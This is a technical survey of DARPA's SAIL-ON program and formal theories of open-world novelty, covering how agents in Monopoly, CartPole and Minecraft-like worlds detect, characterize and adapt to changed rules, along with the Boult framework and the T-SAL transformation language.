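# Formal theories of open-world novelty and DARPA's SAIL-ON program

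## Open-world novelty and the SAIL-ON program

Open-world novelty is a change in an agent's surroundings that violates an explicit or implicit assumption behind the agent or its model of the world. An agent here is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a game player or a robot controller. Engineers usually build or train agents for a fixed set of objects, actions and rules. Research on open-world novelty studies what happens when that set changes without warning, and how an agent could recover without human help. The largest organized test of these questions was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023.

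One of SAIL-ON's test beds was the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes its simulator, GNOME, in which the agent under test plays a tournament of many games against three scripted opponents. Partway through the tournament, the simulator changes something, and the change lasts until the tournament ends. The agent's designers do not know in advance at which game this will happen. For example, the simulator may increase the number of dice from two to three, four or five.

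Rolling three dice instead of two changes what the properties are worth. Park Place and Boardwalk, the two most expensive, are two squares apart. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1/36 chance of landing on Boardwalk in the next move, by rolling a double one. With three dice the chance is zero, because the lowest possible roll is three. Properties of one colour sit close together, so an opponent is now less likely to land on two of them in succession, which lowers the income from owning a whole colour group. The four railroads are far apart and still pay well. An agent that keeps valuing colour groups by the two-dice odds will overpay for them.

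Standard Monopoly is a closed world because an agent's designer knows in advance every kind of object, action and rule the agent will meet. Chess and Go are closed worlds too. A chess program may face a bishop move it has never seen, but it will never face a new piece with its own rules (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*). In an open world, kinds of objects, actions, rules or goals can appear or change after deployment. Some of them may fall outside the agent's task vocabulary, which is the set of object types, predicates, actions and measured quantities that make up its model and its goal.

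Three further terms describe the agent's response. Detection is its report that the world has changed. Characterization is its description of what has changed, for example that there are now three dice. Accommodation is a change in its model or behaviour that restores or improves its performance, such as bidding more for railroads. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, built a Monopoly agent that does all three when the dice change. It reads the number of dice and faces directly from the rolls. Characterizing a loaded die takes longer because a few odd rolls may be luck, so the agent keeps a running estimate of how often each face comes up. It then uses the new odds to forecast the rent it will collect and owe over the next five turns, and uses that forecast to help decide what to buy.

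Ted Senator, who managed SAIL-ON, described the same sequence in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), but made updating the agent's world model a separate fourth step. Thai and colleagues include that update in accommodation.

### What a model leaves out

A planner is a program that works out a course of action from an explicit model. The model lists types of objects (players, properties), predicates, which are statements about those objects that can be true or false ("player 1 is in jail"), and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Many planners accept models written in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Thai and colleagues use a logic programming language instead, but their model has the same kinds of components. In their Monopoly model,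 the preconditions for paying the jail fine are that the player is in jail and has at least $50, and the effects are that the player is out of jail and has $50 less.

Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine. The model predicts a balance of $450, but the simulator shows $477. This mismatch is enough for the agent to detect a change. To characterize the change, the agent treats the fine as an unknown amount between $1 and $500 and discards every value that doesn't produce the observed balance, which leaves only $23. The agent then replaces $50 with $23 and plans with the corrected model.

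This works because the model already had a term for the fine, and only its value was wrong. Thai and colleagues also describe a different kind of change, in which players can suddenly lend each other money. A planner searches through sequences of the actions in its model, checking each action's preconditions and applying its effects. If the model has no action for requesting a loan, even a longer search won't find a sequence that includes one, and the planner may go bankrupt even though an opponent would have lent it the money. Similarly, a plan cannot aim at a condition or check for it if the model's predicates cannot express it. Someone has to add the missing action, or the agent has to discover it, before a plan can include the loan.

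A reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error guided by a numerical reward, may have no written model, but similar assumptions are implicit in it. Its inputs have a fixed format, it picks from a fixed list of actions, and its estimates of their value reflect the prices and odds of its training games. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes a Monopoly learner that encounters a board where half the properties cost five to ten times as much as before. Buying as usual would soon bankrupt it.

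That is a thought experiment, but Kejriwal and Thomas saw a related failure in a public demonstration of GNOME in 2020. They turned every property green except Park Place and Boardwalk, which stayed blue. None of the available players could adapt, including one that used reinforcement learning for some of its decisions. In most runs, two players each ended up with one of the blue properties. Both tried to trade, but neither would sell. Everyone kept collecting $200 for each lap of the board, and the game tended to go on forever.

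Outside games, an implicit assumption can be harder to spot. *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (Baker, 2020) reports Kejriwal's example of a security system that protected an online retailer from cyber-attacks. When the pandemic set off panic buying of toilet paper, the system treated the surge in requests as an attack and blocked the customers.

### Langley's statement of the problem

Pat Langley, an AI researcher then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, put the task into the form of inputs and outputs. In the terms of Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, "expertise" covers whatever knowledge or skill the agent relies on, and it makes no difference whether people wrote it or the agent learned it. Paraphrased, the statement runs:

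- Given: an agent architecture that draws on expertise to operate in a range of environments.
- Given: expertise that yields acceptable performance in those environments.
- Given: a limited amount of experience in an environment where sudden changes, which nobody announces, make performance worse.
- Find: when the environment changed, and what revised expertise would make performance acceptable again.

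His main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle whose expertise is reliable in shallow coastal water. It strays into a region where unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers and sonar echoes are distorted. Near a volcanic vent, upward currents push it about and chemical reactions degrade its batteries. Reinforcement learning could in principle cope with these conditions, but it needs millions of repeated runs, and nobody has a simulator of the vent. The vehicle must rely on the few observations it can make before it is damaged.

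Langley adds two assumptions: changes last long enough to be worth learning about, and they affect only some aspects of the environment, so most of the old expertise stays valid. He concludes that relearning from scratch would waste time and that the agent should find and fix the faulty part of its expertise. He therefore calls for an architecture with four elements: one to perform the task, one to monitor for departures from expectation, one to diagnose their cause, and one to repair the expertise. The case for repair depends on the second assumption, because if a change overturned nearly everything, little of the old expertise would be worth preserving.

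His statement also counts only changes that hurt performance as novelty. DARPA's solicitation for the program, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty more broadly, as "situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". If Park Place and Boardwalk both turned lime green, a colour the Monopoly board never had, that would be novel by DARPA's definition, but Kejriwal and Thomas note that an agent with no means of adapting could keep playing unaffected.

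Several established fields deal with similar problems, and ordinary retraining is the most familiar. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, where a fleet gathers data, developers retrain the software, and every car receives the new version. That process takes time and relies on people, whereas an open-world agent has to notice the change and adjust by itself while it is still working. Senator doubted that retraining could work for military ground vehicles at all, because it would be impractical to collect millions of miles of off-road driving in hostile territory.

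Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning new tasks after deployment, comes closer to open-world AI. Holder and colleagues say it differs because the changes are typically more gradual and stay within what the agent can already do. This is a difference of degree, and some researchers have extended continual learning to image classifiers that must take in items from outside their known classes.

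Open-set classification allows a classifier to label an input as belonging to none of the classes it knows. An ordinary classifier shown an image of a new disease will assign it to one of the old ones. DARPA acknowledged that open-set methods could pick out letters mixed into a set of digits, or animal species absent from the training images, with reasonable accuracy, but objected that they do not apply when the environment, task, context or goals change during execution. For example, extra dice in Monopoly change the consequences of the agent's moves without adding anything to label.

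### How DARPA set up the program

When DARPA announced SAIL-ON in February 2019, Senator asked what a chess program would do if the board grew mid-game, if rooks began to move like bishops, or if the goal changed to capturing all the pawns. The agency's interest was military. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, when Serbian missiles and anti-aircraft guns forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made it harder for their crews to locate targets.

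In the solicitation, which followed on March 15, DARPA bluntly criticized earlier work. It described expert systems, which relied on hand-entered knowledge, as brittle and expensive to update. Case-based reasoning was meant to adapt old solutions to new situations, but in practice it had become a way to look up similar old cases. AlphaGo Zero and Libratus, which played Go and poker, had trained on vast numbers of games whose rules never changed. DARPA also complained that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves.

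The program aimed to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty, create AI systems that act appropriately and effectively in open worlds, and demonstrate and evaluate those systems in several domains, including a military one. Teams in Technical Area 1 built the domains and their novelty generators, the software that injects changes. Teams in Technical Area 2 built the agents, behind a firewall that hid the upcoming novelties from them. Technical Area 3 was a government team that was to check results independently and try the agents on a military application. DARPA wanted methods that did not depend on one domain, so each agent had to face several.

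The 42-month plan had an 18-month first phase for infrastructure and initial capabilities, followed by two 12-month phases for harder challenges and military relevance. Work began in November 2019, according to Baker, and ended in 2023. DARPA selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams. The Monopoly evaluation team, from the University of Southern California and Purdue University, had been allocated $1.2 million by the summer of 2020.

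Holder and colleagues divide the domains into interactive ones, where the agent acts and can explore, and perceptual ones, where it only labels its inputs and gets feedback on its answers. Of the domains below, the first five are interactive, the next two are perceptual, and the last is the separate military domain.

- Monopoly: the agent buys, trades and develops property on a 40-square board and tries to bankrupt its three opponents.
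- Angry Birds: in a research version, Science Birds, the agent launches birds at structures that shelter pigs. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) mentions changes to the physical parameters of existing objects and, at the harder end, hostile newcomers that hinder the agent.
- CartPole: the agent pushes a cart forward, backward, left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In the version that *CartPole Domain* documents, other objects move through the space and may hit the cart or the pole.
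- Minecraft: in PolyCraft, a Minecraft-like world, the agent gathers materials and crafts objects from them.
- ViZDoom: the agent moves and fights in a research version of the first-person shooter Doom.
- Image recognition: the agent names what a picture shows, and classes absent from its training may turn up.
- Activity recognition: the agent names the activity that its input records.
- Scenario Zero: the agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers, whose range may increase. Chadwick and colleagues describe an agent without novelty handling that never registers the longer range and keeps sending aircraft to their destruction.

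SAIL-ON held three major evaluations, each with more types of novelty and more domains than the one before. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types in SAIL-ON's classification, from new objects to new events, in three domains plus the military one. In the final phase, agents also had to characterize each change using that classification, in a language that the agent teams and domain teams had agreed on. One type is goals, defined as the objectives of external agents. In the military domain, Chadwick and colleagues kept the SAIL-ON agent's own goal fixed because changing it would have defeated the purpose of the experiment.

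## Defining novelty from an agent's point of view

DARPA's definition of novelty as a violated assumption leaves open whose assumptions count and how large the violation must be. For example, each roll of a loaded Monopoly die looks ordinary on its own. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) proposed a mathematical framework for settling such cases. It distinguishes novelty in the world, in the agent's observations, and in the agent's internal state. The framework provides tests for whether a given situation is novel and does not need a procedure for generating novelties. Boult and colleagues doubt that any such procedure could cover an open world.

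### The parts of the framework

Boult and colleagues explain the framework with a simpler CartPole than SAIL-ON's, in which the cart moves along a line and the agent pushes it left or right every 0.02 seconds. The framework has these parts:

- World state, w: every quantity relevant to the task, whether or not the agent can observe it. In CartPole this includes gravity (9.8), the masses of the cart (1.0) and the pole (0.1), the strength of a push (10), any other sideways force on the cart (normally 0), and the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. World space, W, is the set of all allowed world states.
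- Observation, x: the information that reaches the agent. In CartPole it consists of four numbers, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Observation space, O, is the set of possible observations.
- Perceptual operator, P: the process that turns a world state into an observation, written x = P(w). In CartPole it passes on those four numbers and drops the rest. In a robot it would include the cameras and any software that processes their images before the agent receives them.
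- Agent state, s: what the agent holds internally, such as the values it assumes for gravity and push strength. A recognition function, f, takes the latest observation and the previous agent state and returns a new agent state and an action, a. For an image classifier, the action is the label it gives.
- Novelty states, N: the agent states that stand for "the world is novel". An agent with no way to report novelty has none.
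- Experience tensor, E: the record of every world state the agent has been through. It is separate from the agent's memory, because it includes quantities that the agent never observed. Only an outside observer with full information, which the authors call an oracle, could hold it.
- Dissimilarity functions, D_w and D_o: measures of how different two world states are for a given task. D_w compares the states themselves, and D_o compares the observations they produce. Both return zero or a positive number.
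- Thresholds, δ_w and δ_o: the dissimilarity above which a state counts as novel.
- Regret, R: the extra loss from the action taken, compared with the best action available.

Regret is R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, b), where ℓ is the loss and b is the best action. In CartPole the loss is 1 if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and 0 otherwise. World regret uses the full state of the world. Observation regret is the regret of the best agent that uses only the observations, and a weaker agent may have higher regret. World regret and observation regret can differ when something hidden interferes, such as an invisible pendulum that sometimes hits the pole. An agent can only estimate its regret, because a sound decision based on limited information may still turn out badly and look like a mistake.

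### Three tests for novelty

Suppose the world is in state w′ at time t. The framework applies a separate test in each of the three places:

- World novelty: min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w
- Observation novelty: min D_o(w, w′) > δ_o
- Agent novelty: f assigns the observation P(w′) to a state in N, or cannot assign it to any agent state.

The minimum runs over every state w in E up to time t − 1. The oracle finds the past state most similar to the new one, and if the dissimilarity between them exceeds the threshold, the new state is novel. The comparison has to stop before time t because a state has zero dissimilarity to itself. The preprint *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) used the record up to and including time t, which would rule out novelty if taken literally.

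The agent test depends only on whether the agent itself judges something to be new. If an agent confidently mistakes something new for something familiar, there is no agent novelty.

The tests can also cover a change in how often things happen. Loading a die is a world novelty if the world state includes the probability of each face, even though no new object or number appears. If the world state includes only the face that lands upward, the tests will miss the change because each roll will match one in the record.

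Combining the three tests gives several named types of novelty. Two more names depend on regret:

- Unanimous novelty passes all three tests. For example, Monopoly switches to three dice, the rolls show three numbers, and the agent reports the change.
- Imperceptible novelty is a world novelty that isn't an observation novelty. For example, a second cart that the sensors do not cover, and that never touches the first, becomes heavier.
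- Faux novelty occurs when the world is not novel but the observation is, or the agent reports that it is. For example, a transmission fault garbles the picture of a familiar scene, or an agent takes a lucky run of sixes for a loaded die.
- Ignored novelty is a world or observation novelty that the agent does not register. For example, gravity increases in CartPole and the agent carries on with the old value.
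- Managed novelty is a world novelty that causes almost no regret. If the agent with the old value of gravity still balances the pole, the change in gravity is managed as well as ignored.
- Nuisance novelty is one where world regret and observation regret disagree significantly. For example, the cart changes colour and the evaluators penalize the agent for missing it, although the agent receives only positions and speeds.

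### CartPole worked through

To apply the tests to CartPole, someone has to choose a dissimilarity function. The obvious choice is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two lists of numbers, but Boult and colleagues reject it. It depends on the units, it takes no account of which quantities affect the task, and it would treat the same CartPole with a different starting angle as a different world. They compare predictions instead:

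D_o(w, w′) = average of [P(T(M(w, x), b)) − P(T(M(w′, x), b))]²

Here w is the old world and w′ is the new one. An agent that is optimal for the old world runs in the new world, and x is an observation it makes there. M inserts the observed positions and speeds into each world without changing hidden quantities such as gravity. T then advances both worlds by one step under b, the agent's chosen action. The formula squares the difference between the two resulting observations and averages over the run. D_o is therefore the average prediction error of an agent that still relies on the old world's physics. Two states from the same world have zero dissimilarity, whatever their starting angles.

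This simplified calculation treats the cart and pole as a single block with a mass of 1.1, ignores the pole's swing, and covers only the change in velocity over one time step of 0.02. The agent pushes right with a force of 10, and an unseen force adds 3 in the same direction.

- Predicted change in velocity: 10 / 1.1 × 0.02 = 0.182
- Observed change in velocity: 13 / 1.1 × 0.02 = 0.236
- Squared error: (0.236 − 0.182)² ≈ 0.003

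This is an observation novelty with a threshold of 0.001 but not with one of 0.01. An unseen force would count as novel above about 1.7 under the lower threshold and above 5.5 under the higher one. There is no physical reason to prefer either threshold. The threshold also has to suit the units. If the velocities are in metres per second, switching to centimetres per second would turn 0.003 into about 30.

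Now suppose there is no sideways force, but each push has a strength of 13 instead of 10. The observed change in velocity is again 0.236, and the squared error is again 0.003. In this calculation the two novelties are equally dissimilar to the normal world, but they have very different effects on the task.

Boult and colleagues measured those effects in the full simulation with a near-optimal agent. At each step, the agent simulates pushing left and pushing right, then chooses the push that should leave the pole closer to upright. It never updates its assumptions about the physics. As expected, dissimilarity rose as the real push strength or sideways force moved further from the value the agent assumed.

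The authors were surprised that performance did not follow the same pattern. The agent balanced the pole just as well when gravity, pole length or push strength changed over a wide range. It failed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past the limit. A sideways force did reduce performance, and the loss grew with the gap between the real force and the assumed one. A sideways force above 10 exceeded the agent's push, so the pole was certain to fall.

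The difference arises because the agent picks the push whose forecast is closer to upright. Its forecasts for a left and a right push lie equally far on either side of what would happen with no push. Assuming the wrong push strength moves both forecasts outward or inward by the same amount, so the same one stays closer to upright. A wrong value for gravity also rarely changes the choice, because gravity pulls the pole further in the direction it already leans. A sideways force shifts both outcomes in the same direction, so an agent that leaves it out can choose the wrong push.

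A stronger push is therefore a world and observation novelty but a managed one, and a sideways force is a novelty worth learning about. Boult and colleagues distinguish such cases by the regret of an agent that was optimal in the old world and now acts in the new one. If that regret is zero, the agent can safely ignore the change. An agent with a wider choice of actions may not be able to ignore a stronger push. If it could also decide how hard to push, it would presumably need to know the strength of its pushes. Holder and colleagues report a similar finding elsewhere in SAIL-ON, where some agents coped without adapting because their approach did not rely on the details that changed.

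### Who chooses the measure

An agent cannot apply the test for world novelty, because it has neither E nor the full world states that D_w compares. In SAIL-ON, the teams that built the simulators could act as the oracle. In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which the evaluation team defined the dissimilarity functions and kept them secret from the team that built the agent. They acknowledge that in the real world nobody knows the actual novelty. The 2021 paper also allows that the world may change in ways that even the oracle did not assume. World novelty is therefore useful for designing and scoring a test, but an agent in the field needs another way to decide what is novel.

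A more serious objection is that the choice of dissimilarity function can determine in advance whether a change counts as novel. A Monopoly board that turns lime green is novel if D_w counts colours, but has a dissimilarity of zero if D_w compares only prices and rents. The CartPole measure compares only movements, so painting the cart could never count as a novelty. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, make this choice explicit in their own version of the theory, where a measure may distinguish every state or ignore changes irrelevant to the task.

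Someone must decide what is irrelevant before the novelty appears, and may decide wrongly. When Kejriwal and Thomas turned nearly every Monopoly property green, games tended to go on forever. An evaluator who had treated colour as decoration would have recorded no novelty. Boult and colleagues themselves advise deciding carefully beforehand what matters to a task, because novel states may affect the task unpredictably.

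They reply that formalization "forces one to specify (or intentionally disregard) the required items in the theory". They do not claim to have found the one correct measure. Each set of functions and thresholds defines a different theory of novelty, and any task has infinitely many such theories. Writing the choices down lets others dispute them. The CartPole result supports this. Because they had to define regret separately from dissimilarity, they discovered that changing gravity would make a poor test of adaptation, since a good fixed agent hardly needs to adapt.

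This answer is good for test designers, but it doesn't help a deployed agent choose a measure. It also limits the sense in which the framework is unifying. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a book by SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group edited by Boult and Scheirer (2024), applies the framework to two versions of CartPole, image classification, handwriting recognition, text and Monopoly. Each domain has its own theory, with its own dissimilarity and regret functions and experiments to check its predictions. The domains share a vocabulary and a procedure, but a dissimilarity of 0.003 in CartPole has no equivalent in Monopoly.

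Boult and colleagues use the framework to predict that novelty will be harder to handle when D_w and D_o disagree, for instance because the agent cannot observe what changed. They also expect difficulty when an image contains several things but the evaluators give it only one label, especially if the label refers to something small. If a photograph of a street is labelled "novel" because of an unfamiliar badge on one coat, an agent could reasonably judge that the street looks normal.

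Read literally, the formula also makes a permanent change novel for only one step. Once the agent has spent a step in the changed world, that world is part of E, so under the CartPole measure every later state from it has zero dissimilarity to something in the record. SAIL-ON treated everything after the change as novel, which makes sense only if the comparison is with experience from before the change. Boult and colleagues seem to intend this, since elsewhere they describe comparing with "non-novel worlds", but their formula omits the restriction.

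Boult, who led the original paper, later pointed out with Windesheim and other colleagues that it introduced thresholds without explaining how to set them and ignored random variation in normal conditions. They add that comparing each new state with every past one takes too much computation. Their version estimates the agent's thresholds from the most extreme values in ordinary runs and gives the agent its own dissimilarity function.

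They also replaced the vague phrase "significantly disagree" in the definition of nuisance novelty with a statistical test. A change is a nuisance if the agent's regret stays within two standard deviations of its normal average while world regret moves more than two standard deviations from its own. Here the agent's regret is the fraction of time it fails to balance the pole, and world regret also reflects whether the agent detected the novelty.

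They tried this on a three-dimensional CartPole with balls moving around the cart. When the balls behaved in new ways, such as aiming for the cart, the agent detected the change in every trial but performed normally in only 46% of them. When the evaluators changed relations between objects, it detected 3% of the changes and performed normally in 99% of trials. When they changed interactions between objects, it detected 1% and performed normally in 98%. The paper classes both of these groups as nuisance novelties. They were not necessarily imperceptible, since the agent received the position and velocity of every ball. But its designers had combined the data from all the balls into one set of values, which may have hidden any pattern between them.

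### Novelty as a gap in the agent's knowledge

Boult and colleagues define world novelty relative to a complete record that the agent does not have. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues instead define novelty relative to the agent's own knowledge. Something is novel to an agent if the agent cannot derive a representation of it from what it knows, whether that knowledge is stored as explicit facts and rules or as the weights of a neural network. For example, a mass spectrometer may be novel to a patient but familiar to the doctor who uses it.

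The same event can be novel under one definition and not under the other. Suppose a designer writes a rule for loans into a Monopoly agent's model, but no player has ever made a loan. The first loan could be a world novelty under Boult and colleagues' definition, because the record contains nothing like it, but it is not novel under Goel and colleagues' definition, because the agent can derive it.

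Goel and colleagues then classify novelties by their effect on planning. Their agent has to craft a pogo stick in a Minecraft-like world, where a new character called the supplier appears. If the agent can no longer get an ingredient without the supplier, the novelty is prohibitive, meaning that every plan the agent can derive from its old knowledge fails but a plan that uses the new knowledge would work. If the supplier only makes a shorter plan possible, the novelty is beneficial. If using the supplier never gives a shorter plan, the novelty is a nuisance, a term Boult and colleagues define differently. A fourth type, obstructive novelty, makes the routine that carries out one of the agent's actions fail, though another plan may avoid that action.

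These categories distinguish losing an old ability from missing a new opportunity, which regret alone does not. An agent that runs into a new obstacle has positive regret, and so does an agent that overlooks a helpful supplier, because the best available action would have used the supplier.

### Changes that sensors cannot reveal

No agent with fixed sensors can distinguish a world with imperceptible novelty from the normal world. Suppose two worlds differ but produce the same observations whatever the agent does. The agent starts in the same internal state in both and receives the same first observation, so f returns the same new state and action. The next observation is then also the same, and this repeats at every step. If the agent makes random choices, their probabilities are the same in both worlds. Better learning or reasoning cannot help, because the observations contain no difference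 to learn from. If the agent reported novelty more readily, it would raise false alarms in the normal world exactly as often as it detected the change.

This argument applies only when D_o is zero for every course of action, and many hidden changes do not meet that condition. The CartPole agent cannot observe gravity or push strength directly, but both affect how the cart and pole move. An invisible pendulum would become detectable when it hit the pole. The second cart is imperceptible because it never affects anything the agent measures.

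A change can also be defined as imperceptible only because the evaluator sets a high threshold. With δ_o at 0.01, the sideways force of 3 is not an observation novelty, even though it changes the velocity readings at every step. An agent with a more sensitive measure could detect it, and the framework allows for agents to report novelties that are defined as imperceptible.

Sometimes the agent needs to try a different action. Prijatelj and colleagues call hypotheses observationally equivalent if the observations so far can neither confirm nor rule out any of them. In the simplified calculation, a push to the right changes the velocity by 0.236 whether the cause is a stronger push or a sideways force. A push to the left separates the two explanations, because the change is −0.236 with a stronger push and −0.127 with a sideways force. Pushing in either direction would reveal nothing about the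 second cart.

An imperceptible change can do damage, unlike the unseen cart in Boult and colleagues' example, which has no effect on the task. Suppose a robot with a camera but no thermometer looks after refrigerated vaccines. If the cooling fails with no visible sign, the vaccines spoil while the robot's observations stay the same. World regret is high, but observation regret is zero because no agent with the same camera could have done better. Under the framework, the failure would therefore count as an imperceptible nuisance novelty.

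Only a change in P, which lies outside the agent's reasoning, can fix this. Someone could install a thermometer, or the robot could turn its camera towards a temperature display, if there is one. But the framework compares new observations with ones made through the old sensors, so changing P may turn a familiar scene into an observation novelty.

A new sensor is also not enough if the agent cannot represent what the sensor measures. Goel and colleagues describe an agent's repertoire of representations as a "hard limit" on the novelties it can capture, and they do not consider agents that could extend that repertoire.

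## Classifying changes to the environment

The definitions so far all refer to an agent, through its record of past worlds, its sensors or its knowledge. A rival approach defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. If Monopoly switches from two dice to three, the novelty is the same for a beginner as for an agent that has already played with three dice.

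The difference between two environments also stays the same however long an agent spends in either of them, whereas world novelty, on a literal reading of its formula, disappears after one step.

This approach needs a way to describe environments and a set of operations, called environment transformations, that turn one description into another.

### Langley's four groups

Langley outlined such a set in 2019. He described an environment as a setting in space and time, structures that occupy the setting, processes that change the structures, and constraints on what can happen. Each part has its own transformations:

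- Space and time: the setting gains or loses volume, or a quantity that varies from place to place changes. For example, a water current reverses.
- Structures: new categories of object appear, such as a new species, or existing ones gain attributes such as texture. This group also covers what other agents perceive and believe, including whom they regard as an ally.
- Processes: hailstorms begin, agents become able to jump, or a sensor develops a blind spot. An existing process may also run at a different rate.
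- Constraints: a natural law changes, such as the temperature at which a reaction can occur. Agents' goals and social norms belong here too, so new rules for a race would count.

A change in one group can affect another, because processes depend on the attributes of objects and places. If the water around an underwater vehicle became more viscous, the vehicle would slow down even though its motors had not changed.

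Langley wrote that a full theory of novelty would need a formal notation, but he did not propose one. He also wanted the theory to produce hypotheses that experiments could test. One hypothesis was that agents would recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities.

### The SAIL-ON hierarchy

That hypothesis came from a list of nine varieties of novelty that DARPA tentatively ranked at the start of SAIL-ON: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Langley matched each one to a part of his framework. For example, he treated object classes as physical structures and capabilities as processes that an agent controls.

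The program revised the list several times. Holder and colleagues give the final version, with examples from chess:

| Group | Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things that have no goals | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | Entities that pursue goals | The opponent plays an unfamiliar opening |
| Single entities | Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes longer over each move |
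| Multiple entities | Relations | Fixed relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops trade starting squares |
| Multiple entities | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | A player who captures a piece also loses one |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Features that belong to no particular entity | Every third turn, all pieces move forward one square |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | The objectives of other agents | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
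| Complex phenomena | Events | Changes of state that no agent directly chooses | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Object classes and object attributes merged into a single type. Representations stopped being a separate type and became part of the description of every type. Capabilities and context were dropped, and agents, actions and events were added. At one stage the sixth type was "rules" instead of "environment". The final list has no separate type for changes in what the tested agent can do, although the chess example for interactions shows that some of these changes fit under interactions.

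The ranking did not become an established scale of difficulty. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, kept the word "hierarchy" only for historical reasons. They write that every type can produce novelties of varying difficulty, although the later types may require more sophisticated models of the world. They leave the question of which types are hard for which agents to future research. Holder and colleagues, looking back on the whole program, report no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance and say that difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

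In the CartPole3D experiment, for example, changes to relations and interactions, fourth and fifth in the list, disrupted the agent far less than new behaviour by the balls did. The experiment covered one agent in one domain, but a ranking that held for all agents and domains would have to account for such cases.

The hierarchy remained useful as a checklist for making tests varied. For example, *NovPhy* (2023), a test bed for physical reasoning, adopted it.

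### A language for transformations

Molineaux and colleagues supplied the kind of notation Langley had asked for, the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL). One part describes particular environments, and the other is a formal logic for making general statements about environments and transformations.

Much of T-SAL comes from PDDL. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which contains the types of objects and the rules for how things change, and a problem, which contains one starting state and one goal. T-SAL keeps the domain but replaces the problem with a scenario generator, which draws starting states at random from specified distributions. Instead of a goal, the generator includes a formula for scoring each agent's performance.

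The domain part of T-SAL is closest to PDDL+, a version of PDDL that can describe continuous change. PDDL+ has actions, which an agent chooses; events, which happen instantly when their triggers hold; and processes, which run for as long as their conditions hold. T-SAL adds events that happen with a given probability, and it records which agent performs an action. It also allows actions and events to create new objects, which Molineaux and colleagues consider necessary for describing an open world. They did not design the language to make planning easy, so existing planners may not be able to use it.

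The 30 R-transformations change the domain, and so change how the environment behaves. Most add or remove something, such as a type, an action, a precondition or an event trigger. T-transformations change the scenario generator, and so change the starting states or the scoring. The letters R and T come from an earlier theory of creativity by Geraint Wiggins.

The CartPole in these examples has movable blocks and can have several carts. This R-transformation makes each push use up part of a budget:

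`AddActionEffect(PUSH, (DECREASE (PUSH-BUDGET ?AG) ?FORCE))`

`?AG` is the agent that pushes, and `?FORCE` is the strength of its push. The new effect subtracts the force from that agent's budget. The complete novelty needs three more steps, which create the budget, allow a push only if the remaining budget is greater than the force, and give every agent a starting budget of 100. If each push has a force of 1, an agent can push 99 times. Its budget is then 1, which is not greater than the force, so it cannot push again.

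This T-transformation doubles the speed at which blocks start:

`AddFluentGenerator(BLOCK-VELOCITY, AllPermutations([blockGroup], RandomInSet([2, -2])))`

A fluent is a quantity or fact that can vary, such as a block's velocity. The original generator gave each block a starting velocity of 1 or −1. The new generator has the same name, so it replaces the original, and every block now starts at 2 or −2. The laws of motion do not change.

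The two kinds often occur together. In the push-budget example, the step that sets the starting budget is a T-transformation, and the other three are R-transformations.

T-SAL cannot describe what an agent can observe. If a robot loses its GPS signal, its surroundings behave as before and only its information changes, so no T-SAL transformation can represent the loss. Langley's framework covered such changes under the processes of perception. T-SAL also does not fully specify how a simulator should run its descriptions.

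### Formal tests for the eight types

Before T-SAL, SAIL-ON's types had only ordinary-language definitions, and Molineaux and colleagues report that different groups applied them to different standards. They therefore wrote a formal test for each type. A test examines a sequence of transformations and decides whether it belongs to the type. In slightly simplified form, with their CartPole examples, the tests are:

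- Objects: the sequence adds a type of object, changes where a type sits in the hierarchy of types, adds a property that objects have, or changes the starting values of such a property. The property must matter to the rules or the scoring. Example: blocks start twice as fast.
- Agents: the same test, applied to agents. Example: other agents push with a random force between 0.5 and 1.5.
- Actions: the preconditions or effects of an action change, and the tested agent is not of a type that can perform it. Example: agents can transfer their cart's velocity to a block.
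- Relations: a property that links at least two entities, and that nothing in the environment alters, is new, has different starting values, or enters or leaves a condition. Example: carts must keep a minimum distance from each block.
- Interactions: an action gains or loses an effect on a property that links at least two entities. Example: an agent can take control of a nearby cart.
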